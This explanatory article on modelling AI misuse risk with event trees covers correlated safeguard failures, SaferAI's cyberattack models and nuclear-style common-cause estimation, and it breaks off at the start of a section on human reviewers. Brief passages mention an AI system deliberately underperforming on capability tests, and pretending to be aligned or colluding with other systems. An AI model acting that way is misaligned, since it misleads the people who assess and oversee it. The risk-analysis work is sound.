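# Adaptive adversaries and correlated failures in AI event trees

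## What an event tree calculates and where independence enters

An event tree is a diagram for estimating how often a harm will occur when several things have to go wrong first. It starts from one initiating event, branches at each later step into success or failure, and ends in outcomes with calculated frequencies. Along with the fault tree, it is a standard tool of probabilistic risk assessment (PRA), the practice of using models to estimate how often accidents happen and how bad they are. PRA developed in the nuclear industry, and analysts now apply it to the misuse of AI models. In that setting, the initiating event might be a user's attempt to get help with a cyberattack or a biological weapon, and each later step is a safeguard that either stops the attempt or misses it.

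To find the frequency of an outcome, the analyst multiplies the probabilities along the path that leads to it. The product is correct only if each probability is conditional on all the earlier events on the path. An analyst who lacks conditional probabilities may multiply whatever probabilities are available, as if the safeguards failed independently. Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, found that published attempts to quantify AI risk tend to overlook dependencies between events.

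### Origin in reactor safety

Reactor engineers turned to event trees because they had no accidents from which to estimate a frequency. By 1975 about 50 large water-cooled reactors were running in the United States, and none had released a significant amount of radioactivity. The main earlier government study, from 1957, had estimated an upper limit for the damage to help Congress legislate on indemnity, and had paid little attention to the probability of an accident. In the early 1970s, according to Nuclear News (2021), the Atomic Energy Commission recruited Norman Rasmussen, a professor of nuclear engineering at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, to estimate probabilities as well as consequences. His team of 60 people took three years to produce the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975), usually called WASH-1400. It put the chance of a core melt at about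 one in 20,000 per reactor per year.

The team had planned to rely on fault trees. A fault tree works backwards from one failure, such as the loss of electric power, to the combinations of broken parts and human errors that could produce it. This works well for estimating how often a single system fails, but poorly for several safety systems that affect one another during an accident, so for those the team borrowed decision trees from business analysis. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Accident Definition and Use of Event Trees* (1975), an appendix to the main study, explains that they were renamed event trees because reactor safety systems are largely automatic, so few decisions follow the initiating event. By contrast, an attacker trying to misuse an AI model can make a decision at every step.

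*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) calls WASH-1400 the first large-scale application of event trees and fault trees, and takes it as an inspiration for work on AI. It also notes that classical PRA fits AI poorly because it assumes that analysts can identify in advance the ways a system fails. That assumption is reasonable for pumps and valves, but much less so for a language model that users can ask anything.

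### How to read a tree

In a simplified example from WASH-1400, the initiating event is a large break in a reactor's cooling pipes. Four systems then affect the outcome: electric power, emergency core cooling, the equipment that removes radioactivity from the air inside the building, and the containment building itself. The analyst writes them across the top of the page, roughly in the order they come into play. A line runs from the initiating event across the page and splits under each heading into an upper branch for success and a lower branch for failure. Each route from the initiating event to the far side of the page is a path, and the outcome at its end is an end state, such as an intact core or a large release of radioactivity. Four two-way splits give 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 paths.

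Many of those 16 cannot occur. The other three systems all need electricity, so they fail whenever power does, and the analyst removes about half the tree. Suppose each system fails once in every 100 times the plant needs it. Multiplying the four probabilities gives a one in 100 million chance that everything fails after a pipe break. But losing power alone disables the other three systems, so the real chance is about one in 100.

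The Nuclear Regulatory Commission reported that such corrections often raised the predicted probabilities significantly. For one of the two reactor types, the team began with about 130,000 potential accident sequences and ended with 78 that could matter to the risk. Of these, 51 involved the failure of only one system or element. Since most of the sequences that could matter were this short, a tree whose low overall probability comes from multiplying many small factors deserves some suspicion.

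### Three safeguards and a thousand attempts

Take a hosted AI assistant, one that users reach through the developer's own servers. All the numbers that follow are invented. The assistant faces 1,000 serious misuse attempts a year and has three safeguards:

- trained refusal: the model has learned to decline harmful requests;
- a message classifier: a separate program screens what users send and what the model answers;
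- account monitoring: staff and software look for suspicious patterns in a user's history and suspend accounts.

The developer tests each safeguard on its own, against a representative set of attempts, and finds that each misses 1 attempt in 10.

The initiating event is a misuse attempt, which occurs 1,000 times a year. An attempt that any safeguard stops goes no further, so the tree has only four end states: refusal stops the attempt, the classifier stops it, monitoring stops it, or it succeeds. Multiplying the three miss rates gives 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001, so one of the 1,000 attempts succeeds each year on average.

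Whether that answer is right depends on a rule of probability called the chain rule. Let A stand for "refusal misses the attempt", B for "the classifier misses it" and C for "monitoring misses it". Then

P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B).

Paté-Cornell (2025), in *Quantitative Risk Analysis*, gives the rule for two events, P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B given A), and calls it essential to calculating any scenario's probability because it accounts for dependencies. The rule holds whether or not the events influence one another. Multiplying P(A), P(B), and P(C) directly requires the extra assumption that the events are independent, meaning that learning that some of them happened does not change the probability of the others. Then P(B given A) equals P(B), P(C given A and B) equals P(C), and the plain multiplication is correct.

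Of the 1,000 attempts, 100 get past the trained refusal. The analyst needs the share of those 100 that the classifier misses, but the developer's test measured the share it misses among all attempts. The 100 are not a random sample, because they were worded well enough to get past the model. A user who has disguised a request as fiction, or broken it into harmless-looking pieces, may well have disguised it from the classifier too.

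Suppose the sharing is perfect, so that every attempt that beats refusal also beats the classifier and the monitoring. Both conditional probabilities are then 1, the product is 0.1 × 1 × 1 = 0.1, and the same tree gives 100 successes a year. In an intermediate case, if the classifier misses 3 in 10 of the attempts that reach it and monitoring misses half of those, the product is 0.1 × 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.015, or 15 successes a year.

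| End state (attempts per year) | Independent failures | Partly shared failures | Perfectly shared failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal stops the attempt | 900 | 900 | 900 |
| Classifier stops it | 90 | 70 | 0 |
| Monitoring stops it | 9 | 15 | 0 |
| Attempt succeeds | 1 | 15 | 100 |

All three columns are consistent with the developer's test results, because in each one every safeguard taken alone can miss exactly 1 attempt in 10. The developer therefore cannot tell which column describes the real system by testing the safeguards one at a time, however many attempts it runs. It can conclude that the total is at most 100 a year, since refusal alone stops 900 attempts. The total could also fall below one a year if the developer trained the classifier specifically on requests that get past refusal, because the two safeguards might then rarely miss the same attempt.

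### Independence as a shortcut

An event tree does not require failures to be independent. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission wrote that the form of the tree "does not imply independence among failure events", and its analysts gave the same system different failure probabilities on different paths. For example, in one of the reactor designs, a single control system automatically starts both the equipment that removes heat after an accident and the equipment that removes radioactivity. On a path where radioactivity removal has worked, the control system must have sent its signal, so the analyst leaves control faults out of the failure probability for heat removal. The analyst includes them on a path where radioactivity removal has failed, because a control fault may be the reason it failed.

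A branch probability is the probability of one outcome at a branch given everything that has happened earlier on that path. The correct calculation for the AI assistant needs three numbers, as the shortcut does, but they are harder to get. To measure P(C given A and B), the developer has to test monitoring on attempts that have already beaten both refusal and the classifier. If failures were independent, a trial of 1,000 attempts would leave only about 10 of those, too few for a reliable miss rate. Independence usually enters a tree when the developer lacks the conditional number and uses the figure from the separate test instead, without anyone having argued that the failures are independent.

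Reactor engineers knew that assuming independence was dangerous. Reliability studies before WASH-1400 had generally predicted failure rates so low that they contradicted common experience, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission warned of "serious errors" if analysts assume that all failures are independent. Newer fields have made similar assumptions. Jackson and colleagues note that some models in the style of Factor Analysis of Information Risk, a widely known framework for quantifying cyber risk, treat their variables as independent or only weakly correlated.

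Multiplying unconditional probabilities is sometimes justified. To calculate the chance of a given level of harm to the public, Rasmussen's team multiplied the probability of a radioactive release by the probability of particular weather and the probability that a certain number of people lived downwind. The team first checked whether these were connected. An accident and the local population density could hardly affect each other, and records from many sites seemed to show no strong link between population and weather. Violent weather might conceivably cause an accident, but its turbulence would also dilute the radioactivity very quickly, so the two effects would roughly cancel. This reasoning is informal, and the last step is open to challenge, but the team considered each pair and explained why it set aside the one mechanism it proposed. An AI misuse tree that multiplies unconditional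 probabilities should include at least this much justification.

### Where the shortcut can fail

**Between safeguards on one path.** A common-cause failure occurs when several components or safeguards fail through one shared cause. WASH-1400, which uses the term "common mode failure", gives the example of three separate systems that supply water to a reactor or its containment but draw on the same storage tank, so an empty tank disables all three. Paté-Cornell adds outside events such as floods and earthquakes, which affect every part of a system at once. In the AI assistant, the shared cause could be training data. If the developer trained the model and the classifier on the same collection of harmful requests, a style of request missing from that collection may get past both. Engineers often measure this overlap with the beta factor, the share of a component's failures whose cause also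 disables its redundant partners.

An attacker's choice of route is not independent of the defences if the attacker is an adaptive adversary, one who observes or tests the defences and changes the plan accordingly. Such an attacker looks for the weakest defence, whereas a reactor pipe does not break because the emergency cooling is weakest there. The frequency at the start of each path therefore depends on the safeguards further along it. If the developer strengthens one route and leaves another alone, last year's figures for where attempts came from no longer reliably predict where they will come from next. How far the attempts shift depends on the attacker's decision rule, such as whether the attacker prefers the cheapest route or the one most likely to succeed.

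Rasmussen's team faced this difficulty when many people asked them to cover sabotage. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission conceded that the team had found no convincing way to estimate the probability of sabotage against any target. The team instead set a limit on the damage, stating that sabotage could not have worse consequences than the largest accident already in the study. Nuclear security also uses a design basis threat (DBT), which is a specified attacker, with stated numbers, skills and equipment, whom a facility must be able to defeat. Engineers have to show that the defences hold against that attacker, but they don't need to estimate how likely an attack is.

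**Between deployments of one model.** WASH-1400 estimates the risk for the whole American fleet by multiplying the risk for one reactor by the number of reactors. At one core melt per 20,000 reactor-years, 100 reactors have a 1 in 200 chance of a melt each year. The equivalent for AI is to multiply by the number of deployments, where a deployment is one use of a model in one product, organisation or user account. Reactors are separate machines of varying design, and a cracked pipe in one does not crack the pipes in the others, but deployments of the same model share its learned weaknesses. Someone who finds a bypass, a working way past a safeguard, can probably use it the same day in every other deployment with that safeguard, and keep using it until the developer fixes the fault. If the figure for a single deployment is right, multiplying still gives the right average number of successful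 attacks. But those attacks come in clusters with quiet years between them, so an analyst who treats the deployments as independent will badly underestimate the chance of a very bad year.

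## Checking what an existing AI misuse model assumes

The most developed public attempt to calculate AI misuse risk from a chain of probabilities comes from SaferAI, a research organisation. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, set out the general method. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, applied it to nine kinds of cyberattack, ranging from phishing by an amateur to espionage by the top hacking unit of a leading state. Each of the nine models multiplies four factors:

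expected damage per year = number of actors × attempts per actor per year × probability that an attempt succeeds × damage per successful attempt.

An actor can be an individual, a criminal gang or a state unit. SaferAI first estimates the factors for actors who get no real help from AI, which it calls the baseline. It then estimates them for actors using an AI system of a given ability, and the increase over the baseline is the uplift.

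SaferAI leaves safeguards out of its models by assuming that every actor has full use of the AI system, either through a bypass or by running a modified copy of a model that anyone can download. Murray and colleagues defend this assumption by citing reports that determined attackers could still get past the safeguards of leading models. They suggest adding a fifth factor later, the probability that an actor gains unrestricted access. An analyst could estimate that probability with an event tree like the one for the hosted assistant. But the actors who get past the safeguards are probably more skilled than the rest, so the analyst would also have to re-estimate their probability of success instead of reusing the figure for the average gang.

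### A ransomware attack as a path

Human experts estimated the uplift for only one of the nine models. In it, a gang of about ten people with about $1 million breaks into a small or medium-sized company through a flaw in its public-facing software, copies its files, encrypts its systems and demands a ransom. SaferAI's most likely baseline values are 10 such gangs making 200 attempts each per year. To estimate how many attempts succeed, it divides an attempt into steps from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' tactics. The gang has to succeed at every step, so the probability for the whole path is a product:

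P(path) = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₖ.

SaferAI did not ask the experts about steps that already succeed at least 85% of the time without AI. Six steps remain in this model, and the last column shows the running product of their baseline values.

| Step | Baseline chance of success | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| Getting into the network | 60% | 60% |
| Running malicious code | 50% | 30% |
| Gaining administrator rights | 70% | 21% |
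| Moving to other machines | 65% | 13.7% |
| Encrypting the company's systems | 80% | 10.9% |
| Obtaining a ransom | about 30% | 3.3% |

With 2,000 attempts a year, 3.3% would mean about 66 paid ransoms, and the easier steps would bring the number down further.

An attacker may also have several routes to the same goal. For K alternative paths, SaferAI calculates the probability that at least one succeeds as

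P(at least one) = 1 − (1 − P₁) × (1 − P₂) × … × (1 − P_K).

Each bracket is the chance that one path fails, so their product is the chance that all of them fail. If two paths each succeed 20% of the time, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.36. If the paths share a step, SaferAI calculates that step once. Suppose both paths begin with the same break-in, which works half the time, and then continue separately, with each continuation working 40% of the time. Each path still has a 20% chance of success, but the chance that at least one succeeds is now 0.5 × (1 − 0.6 × 0.6) = 0.32.

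### From nine experts to a distribution

Little public data links an AI system's test scores to the success of real attacks, so SaferAI used expert elicitation, a structured procedure for obtaining probability estimates from experts. Nine of the 43 cybersecurity experts it approached took part. The questions used tasks from Cybench, a benchmark of hacking-competition puzzles, and BountyBench, a benchmark of real software flaws from programmes that pay people to report them. Each expert had to assume that a particular task was the hardest one an AI system could reliably solve, then estimate, for example, how often a gang with that system would gain administrator rights.

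Ten factors in the ransomware model needed expert estimates: the six steps, the number of gangs, the attempts per gang, the size of the ransom and the cost of recovery. Each factor was paired with five benchmark tasks, so every expert had 50 questions to answer. For each question, they gave the lowest and highest plausible values, a best guess and their confidence that the truth lay within the range. They then discussed their reasoning in a workshop run by experienced forecasters and answered again.

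SaferAI combines the experts' answers by Monte Carlo simulation. In each of many draws, the program picks one expert, takes a random value for every factor from that expert's ranges, and multiplies the values. The results form a distribution of expected yearly damage.

Murray and colleagues want to support claims of the form "X% probability of more than $Y in annual damages", but they state that all the randomness in the simulation comes from uncertainty about the inputs, and none from luck in a particular year. The output distribution therefore shows how unsure the experts are about damages in an average year. It cannot give the chance of an exceptionally bad year, which regulators often want to know.

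### Results from the nine models

SaferAI compared the baseline with two levels of AI ability. The first was the best available in October 2025, when the leading systems solved 55% of the Cybench tasks tested and 12.5% of BountyBench's flaw-finding tasks. The second was a hypothetical system that could solve nearly all the tasks in both benchmarks. At the October 2025 level, expected damage rose in seven of the nine models, most of all in amateur phishing, and it rose again with the hypothetical system. No single factor explained the increases across the models, but the number of attempts per actor was never the largest contributor.

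Expected damage fell in the other two models, which covered state espionage and ransomware attacks on large companies. Part of this drop is an artefact of the simulated experts that produced the AI estimates for those models. Their ranges were often narrower and more symmetrical than the baseline ranges, and cutting off a long upper tail lowers the average even if the most likely value stays the same.

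The simulated experts were five invented characters, such as a malware analyst and a threat intelligence analyst, all played by one AI model, Claude Sonnet 4.5. They supplied the AI estimates for eight of the nine models. Murray and colleagues compared them with the human experts on the ransomware model. On probabilities, the two groups differed by less than 6% on average. On quantities such as the number of gangs, the simulated experts were often lower, by up to 70%. Gaps in the same direction compound when the factors are multiplied. If three factors are each 70% lower, their product is 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.027 times the human figure, or 97% lower. In places, the humans' estimate of the total increase was more than ten times the simulated one. Because one AI model played all five characters, their estimates are much closer to one opinion than to five, and agreement among them is weak evidence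 that they are right.

SaferAI advises against using the exact numbers for decisions, and the gap between the two groups is reason enough to follow that advice.

### Dependences that SaferAI keeps

SaferAI asks experts for the probability of each step given that all earlier steps succeeded, so its step estimates are branch probabilities, as the chain rule requires. Several experts applied this condition when they put the encryption step near 100% for a very capable AI system, reasoning that a gang that had completed all the earlier steps would already know the company's network well.

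The baseline data are less reliable on this point. SaferAI supports its 50% chance of running malicious code with figures suggesting that about half of companies had antivirus software and about half had more advanced monitoring, and it warns that its sources are weak. These figures describe companies in general, but the relevant figure is the one for companies that a gang has just entered through unpatched software. A company that neglects its updates may well neglect its monitoring too. If so, 50% is too low. The separate test of the hosted assistant's classifier also drew on the wrong population.

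The chain rule conditions each step on all the earlier ones, but Murray and colleagues argue that conditioning on the step immediately before is enough, because the attack fails if any step fails. That is sufficient only if reaching a step proves that the attacker completed everything before it. If three steps each have a 50% chance of success, the third always has the same outcome as the first, and the second is independent of both, the true probability of success is 0.5 × 0.5 × 1 = 0.25. Conditioning the third step only on the second gives 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.125. A strictly sequential break-in avoids the problem, but SaferAI notes that real attacks may use tactics in a different order or repeat them. When asking an expert to estimate a step's probability, it is safer to specify "given that every earlier step has succeeded".

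SaferAI's model also captures a dependence between steps through the benchmark score. An AI system that is good at writing malware is probably also good at avoiding detection. SaferAI estimates the chance of success at every uplifted step for a stated level of ability, so these chances rise together as that level rises.

The simulation also keeps each expert's answers together. Suppose one expert gives three steps a 20% chance each and another gives them 60% each. Their products are 0.008 and 0.216, which average 0.112. If the program mixed the two experts' answers, the average would be 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.064, and all three 60% estimates would appear together in only one draw in eight. But the program draws each factor within one expert's answers separately, so an expert who suspects that all six guesses are too low for the same reason can't express that.

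### Dependences that SaferAI drops

The formula for alternative paths assumes that they succeed or fail independently. It gave 0.36 in the example with two 20% paths, but the true figure is 0.20 if a single defence decides both, so that they always succeed or fail together. Ignoring a shared weakness makes the risk look too high across alternative paths, whereas it usually makes the risk look too low along a single path. Each cyber model follows one overall route, so the assumption about alternatives matters only within a step, where an attacker can try two techniques, such as deceiving an employee and exploiting a software flaw.

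The larger omission is the link between the chance of success and the number of attackers. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that more actors would probably try an attack that succeeds more often, but say they left this out for computational reasons. Suppose two situations are equally likely. In one, 10 gangs succeed in 2% of attempts; in the other, 30 gangs succeed in 6%. If each gang makes 200 attempts a year, the first situation produces 40 successes a year and the second 360, an average of 200. A simulation that draws the number of gangs and the success rate independently gives an average of 20 × 200 × 0.04 = 160, and reaches 360 in a quarter of draws instead of half. SaferAI's model captures part of the link, because its experts could raise the number of gangs for a more capable AI system. But it doesn't account for more gangs attempting attacks when these prove easier than expected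 at a given level of AI capability.

Helping attackers get past the early steps can also reduce the number of attempts they make, a link that is easier to overlook. SaferAI based its estimate of attempts partly on working time, assuming that half of attempts fail after one day of work, a quarter fail after five days, and a quarter take ten, for an average of 4.25 days. If AI helped more attempts get past the early steps, so that a quarter stopped after one day, a quarter after five, and half ran the full ten, the average would be 6.5 days. The same gang could then make about a third fewer attempts, unless AI also sped up the work.

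The estimate of the number of gangs also assumes independence. SaferAI starts from about 700 groups that rent ransomware from larger suppliers and estimates that about 200 are gangs of the right size. It then multiplies by the share that target companies of this size (40%), the share that both steal and encrypt data (40%) and the share that enter through software flaws (29%) to get roughly 10. The 40% for stealing and encrypting comes from ransomware attacks in general, yet SaferAI argues elsewhere in the model that this combination takes skill and suits a capable gang better than a weak one. If every gang that enters through software flaws also steals and encrypts data, the estimate rises to 23, which is within SaferAI's stated range of 1 to 40 but more than twice its most likely value.

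All nine models rely on the same two benchmarks to measure what AI can do, so one error could affect them all. If testers fail to bring out an AI system's full ability, or the system deliberately underperforms, every model will underestimate the risk. Murray and colleagues expect that if they included the probability of this, it would outweigh any other input. Agreement among the models is therefore no evidence that the scores are right.

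### An objection about profits and losses

After SaferAI published a summary of the method, a critic argued that multiplying these factors ignores how attackers and defenders usually react to profitable attacks. Very profitable attacks attract many more attackers, and companies that lose a lot of money improve their defences, so later attacks earn less. The critic would rather ask experts to estimate total damage directly, since they can account for these reactions. The critic also distrusted easy agreement on narrow questions. If experts agree on every input but disagree about the total, they must disagree with how SaferAI combines the inputs.

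SaferAI's researchers accepted that the reactions are real and said that the static design was probably the models' biggest drawback. They could link the factors statistically, for instance with a copula, but experts would have to estimate more parameters, and bad estimates might do more harm than good. They defended narrow questions because experts found them easier to reason about. Experts already interpreted even the narrow questions differently, and a single question about total damage might lead each expert to imagine a different attack.

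Estimating correlations would burden the experts, but less than the reply implies. Jackson and colleagues point out that the number of pairs of parameters grows quadratically, so a model with five parameters has 10 pairs and one with ten has 45. The ransomware model has ten parameters, and 45 correlations would be too much to ask of nine busy experts. But the critic's objection does not require them. Treating the six steps as one overall chance of success leaves five quantities and 10 pairs, and the dispute about attackers concerns only the pair linking success to the number of gangs. Leaving that correlation out amounts to setting it at zero, which neither side thinks is correct. One extra question could cover it, such as "If twice as many attempts succeeded, how many gangs would there be a year later?" SaferAI could also rerun the simulation with no link, a moderate link and a strong one,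 without taking any more of the experts' time.

The critic is therefore right about the damage totals. Over a single year, they are probably too low for any attack that AI makes much more profitable, since SaferAI expects attackers to adopt AI faster than defenders. Over several years, they could be too low or too high, because better defences would reduce the damage. Asking experts only for a total would not settle the matter, because nobody could check whether their figures allowed for new attackers and better defences. SaferAI's breakdown is still useful for finding the step where attackers fail most often, which does not depend on the number of gangs. The researchers say they would like to collect direct estimates of the total too and compare them with the calculated ones. A direct estimate far above the calculated one would be a good reason to look for a link missing from the model.

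### Bayesian networks and broad bands

SaferAI already draws its models as Bayesian networks, diagrams in which each node is an event or quantity and the arrows show what its probability depends on, but it uses few arrows. Krystal Jackson and colleagues compare SaferAI's approach with an alternative they propose, which starts from the causes that affect the whole system and includes defences as separate nodes. Their model is meant to estimate the probability that an AI-enabled cyber threat crosses a preset threshold, such as one that would trigger a pause in deployment.

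This design can represent a defence that affects several steps, which a simple product cannot, but it can require many more estimates. A node that depends on three yes-or-no causes needs a probability for each of 2³ = 8 combinations, and one that depends on ten needs 1,024. The arrows also cannot form a loop, so the basic version cannot show a cycle in which attacks lead to losses, losses lead to better defences, and better defences lead to fewer attacks. An analyst can represent this cycle by repeating the nodes for each month or year, but every repetition adds more estimates.

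Wisakanto and colleagues, in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (2025), avoid most of this precision. They place likelihood and severity in broad bands, each spanning orders of magnitude, and Murray and colleagues report their suggested formula for likelihood:

P(harmful scenario) = P(capability exists) × P(capability misused, given that it exists) × P(harm occurs, given misuse).

The formula includes all the conditions, so it does not assume independence. The last two terms are hard to estimate because the assessor has to judge the attackers and all the safeguards together. Broad bands reflect how rough that judgement is. A modest dependence may not change the band, but a strong one will. The hundredfold difference in the hosted assistant example would move the estimate by two bands if each band covered a factor of ten.

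SaferAI's breakdown into steps is the most useful of the three designs for a developer deciding which safeguard to improve, if someone adds the safeguards to it. The larger network is better when one defence affects many steps and there is enough evidence to fill in its tables. Bands suit a first look at a risk when nobody can justify an estimate to within a factor of ten.

None of this is unique to SaferAI. Jackson and colleagues drew on a workshop with 22 experts and found that most current AI risk models assume independent parameters, which is rarely justified. They also found that most models are static, following one likely attack against one assumed set of defences, while real attackers and defenders change tactics during an attack and from month to month. Modellers can build in those reactions or replace their models often, but workshop participants worried that the field lacks the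 resources to keep up. Murray, Jackson and Wisakanto all co-wrote the paper, so the criticism comes partly from the people who designed these methods.

### Questions to ask of any such model

1. Where did each probability come from, and had the attempts or targets in that data already passed every earlier step?
2. If the model includes alternative routes, could one defence block them all?
3. If attacks succeeded twice as often, which other inputs would change, and does the calculation change them?
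4. Did the analyst multiply population shares to get the number of attackers, and do those shares overlap?
5. Does the simulation keep each expert's answers together, and do the experts have separate sources of knowledge?
6. Which input affects the most factors, and what happens to the total if that input is wrong?
7. Does the final range describe uncertainty about an average year, or how much the damage could vary from one year to the next?
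8. What date and what defences do the estimates assume, and what event would make the analyst redo them?

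## Estimating how often several safeguards fail together

The developer of the hosted assistant knows that each of its three safeguards misses 1 attempt in 10 and wants to know how often all three miss the same attempt. Reactor engineers have the same problem with backup pumps and generators. They list what the components have in common, group the components that could fail from the same cause, and estimate how much of the failure rate in each group comes from shared causes.

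### Listing what the safeguards share

Guidance from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, or NRC, describes a common-cause group as a set of components with a high potential for failing from the same cause, usually because they are alike in mission, manufacturer, maintenance or environment. For AI safeguards, the list should cover at least the base model, the training data, the policy text that defines misuse, the vendor and the test team. Suppose the developer fills it in like this:

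| What they might share | Trained refusal | Message classifier | Account monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | Model X | Smaller version of model X | None |
| Training data | Collection of harmful requests | Same collection | Past account histories |
| Policy text | Company misuse policy | Same policy | Same policy |
| Vendor | The developer | The developer | Outside company |
| Test team | Internal team | Internal team | Outside company |

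Refusal and the classifier clearly belong in one group. Monitoring shares only the policy text with them, so the developer can leave it out of the group and deal with the policy separately. If the policy omits a kind of misuse that makes up 0.5% of attempts, all three safeguards may let those attempts through, which would add as many as five successes a year. The tests would not reveal this, because testers following the same policy would not count those attempts as misuse.

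Safeguards from different vendors can be less independent than they look. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) points out that two organisations with separate staff, management and budgets can still license the same model or train on the same public text. They can also share the software tools around the models and the method of checking, according to the paper. Using different methods can help because a fixed limit on requests per hour, for example, does not have the blind spots of a trained classifier.

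*Monoculture Robust Learning* (Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold, 2026) analyses mathematically what happens when a rare kind of case is missing from training data that several models share. If 1 in 1,000 harmful requests is of a certain kind, a random sample of 1,000 harmful requests has a 37% chance of containing none of that kind. Every model trained on that sample may then miss such requests, and retraining on the same sample does not help. With a sample of 5,000, the chance falls below 1%. Collecting separate data for each safeguard also helps, because the same gap is then unlikely to appear in all of them.

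*AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) uses a similar grid to compare seven methods of training AI systems to behave safely against seven conditions that could defeat them, such as an AI system only pretending to be aligned, or several systems colluding. Three of the methods take few resources to add to current models: learning from human feedback, learning from AI feedback, and weak-to-strong generalisation, in which a weaker supervisor trains a stronger model. Five of the seven conditions could defeat all three. A better combination pairs debate, in which two AI systems argue before a human judge, with representation engineering, which detects and alters patterns inside a model. The two share only one clear weakness in the grid, which is that training might generalise in dangerous ways.

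Dung and Mai reasoned about each cell without counting any failures, and the grid is sometimes inconsistent with their reasoning. In the grid, deception and collusion do not threaten iterated amplification, a technique in which a human splits hard tasks among weaker AI systems, but Dung and Mai write in the text that the technique may be prone to both. An analyst can use a grid like this to help decide which safeguards to group, but not to calculate a probability.

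Some shared dependencies belong in the event tree. If the classifier and the monitoring software both read messages from one server, neither can read them during an outage, and the analyst can add the outage as an event with its own probability. *Common-Cause Failure Parameter Estimates with Causal Alpha Factor Model, Component-Specific Priors* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) recommends this for digital control systems in reactors, where one fault can disable several pieces of equipment. The methods below are for shared weaknesses that analysts cannot model as separate events.

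### The beta factor

The beta-factor model divides each safeguard's miss rate into a shared part and a separate part. If Q is the miss rate and β is the beta factor, the shared part is βQ and the separate part is (1 − β)Q. All three safeguards miss an attempt either because the shared cause defeats them together or because three separate failures coincide:

P(all three miss) ≈ βQ + ((1 − β)Q)³.

With a miss rate of 0.1 and a beta of 0.1, this gives 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.09³ ≈ 0.0107. About 11 of the 1,000 attempts succeed each year instead of one, and ten of the 11 come from the shared part. The formula is approximate because it ignores attempts on which both kinds of failure occur, but these are too rare to matter here.

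| Beta | Successes per year |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1 |
| 0.01 | 2 |
| 0.05 | 6 |
| 0.1 | 11 |
| 0.3 | 30 |
| 1 | 100 |

Even a beta of 0.01 doubles the number of successes. The intermediate case in the first section, with 15 successes a year, corresponds to a beta of about 0.14.

When part of the failure rate is shared, adding another safeguard of the same kind helps very little. A fourth safeguard in the group, also with a miss rate of 0.1, would reduce the total from 10.7 to 10.1 successes a year, while one with the same miss rate that failed independently of the others would reduce it to 1.1. Halving the miss rate of all three existing safeguards would roughly halve the total if beta stayed the same. If the three failed independently, it would cut the total to an eighth.

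How the safeguards are grouped can matter more than the exact value of beta. The calculation above puts all three in one group. If only refusal and the classifier share a group, they both miss with probability 0.01 + 0.09² = 0.0181. With independent monitoring, the probability that all three miss is 0.00181, or about two successes a year. The NRC warns in its guidance that uncertainty about such choices can lead analysts to overestimate shared failures, so putting every safeguard in one group to be safe can overstate the risk.

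### How nuclear analysts estimate the shared part

The beta-factor model assumes that a shared cause disables the whole group. Nuclear analysts now mostly use more detailed models, described in the NRC guide NUREG/CR-5485, that also allow a cause to disable only some of the components. One of these is the alpha-factor model. For a group of m components, the alpha factor for k failures is

αₖ = nₖ / (n₁ + n₂ + … + nₘ),

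where nₖ is the number of recorded events in which one cause disabled exactly k of them.

An alpha factor is a share of events, while beta is a share of one component's failures. Suppose a developer records 100 events in which something got past at least one of three safeguards. In 90 of them one safeguard failed, in 7 two failed, and in 3 all three failed, so α₃ is 3%. But the events contain 90 + 14 + 9 = 113 individual failures, or about 38 per safeguard. Three of those 38 happened when all three safeguards failed, so beta is about 8%. Using 3% instead would understate beta by more than half.

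The counts for reactors come from a database that Idaho National Laboratory maintains for the NRC. The laboratory revises its estimates every five years. *CCF Parameter Estimations, 2020 Update* (Ma and Kvarfordt, 2022) gives estimates based on data through 2020, which replace the older figures in NUREG/CR-5497. The analysts start with a prior, an initial estimate drawn from many components, and adjust it using the failures recorded for the specific component.

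Estimates depend heavily on the type of component. Ma and colleagues report that priors based only on strainers, which filter debris out of cooling water, are two to three times the general prior, while those for pumps and generators are 40–70% below it. The cause of failure also matters. For one class of motor-driven pumps, about 1.1% of failure events involve two pumps, compared with about 3.5% of those with environmental causes, such as debris or heat. Because estimates vary this much among reactor parts, an analyst has little reason to use a reactor beta for an AI classifier.

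Even the nuclear industry is running short of data on common-cause failures. The database contains 164 common-cause events from 1997–2001 but only 13 from 2017–2020, and only two of those 13 were complete failures of a group. Ma and colleagues expect estimation to become harder and say analysts may need a new method.

AI developers have much less usable data. A pump that fails to start during a routine test leaves a record, but an attempt that gets past every safeguard may go unnoticed and unrecorded. No public database records how many safeguards each bypass defeated and why. Old counts can also become obsolete within months if a developer replaces a model or classifier, whereas similar pumps stay in service for decades.

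A developer can create some of the missing data by sending 1,000 test attempts through the system with blocking switched off, so that every safeguard records a verdict on every attempt. The testers need a version of the model that does not refuse, so that the classifier can judge the answers too. If 11 attempts get past all three safeguards, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from about 5 to 20 per 1,000, which corresponds to a beta between about 0.05 and 0.19. This range is wide but far more informative than three separate miss rates. The estimate applies only to attempts like those in the test, since attackers who learn from each refusal may succeed more often. A developer with no joint test can calculate the total for betas from 0.05 to 0.3 and see whether any decision changes.

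### A human reviewer behind an automated flag

Many systems have a person check the software's decisions. Alan Swain and Henry Guttmann set out the Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction (THERP) in a 1983 handbook for the NRC, NUREG/CR-1278. THERP's formulas for this situation give the probability that a person fails at a task when the previous task has already failed. In these formulas, N is the person's failure rate when working independently.

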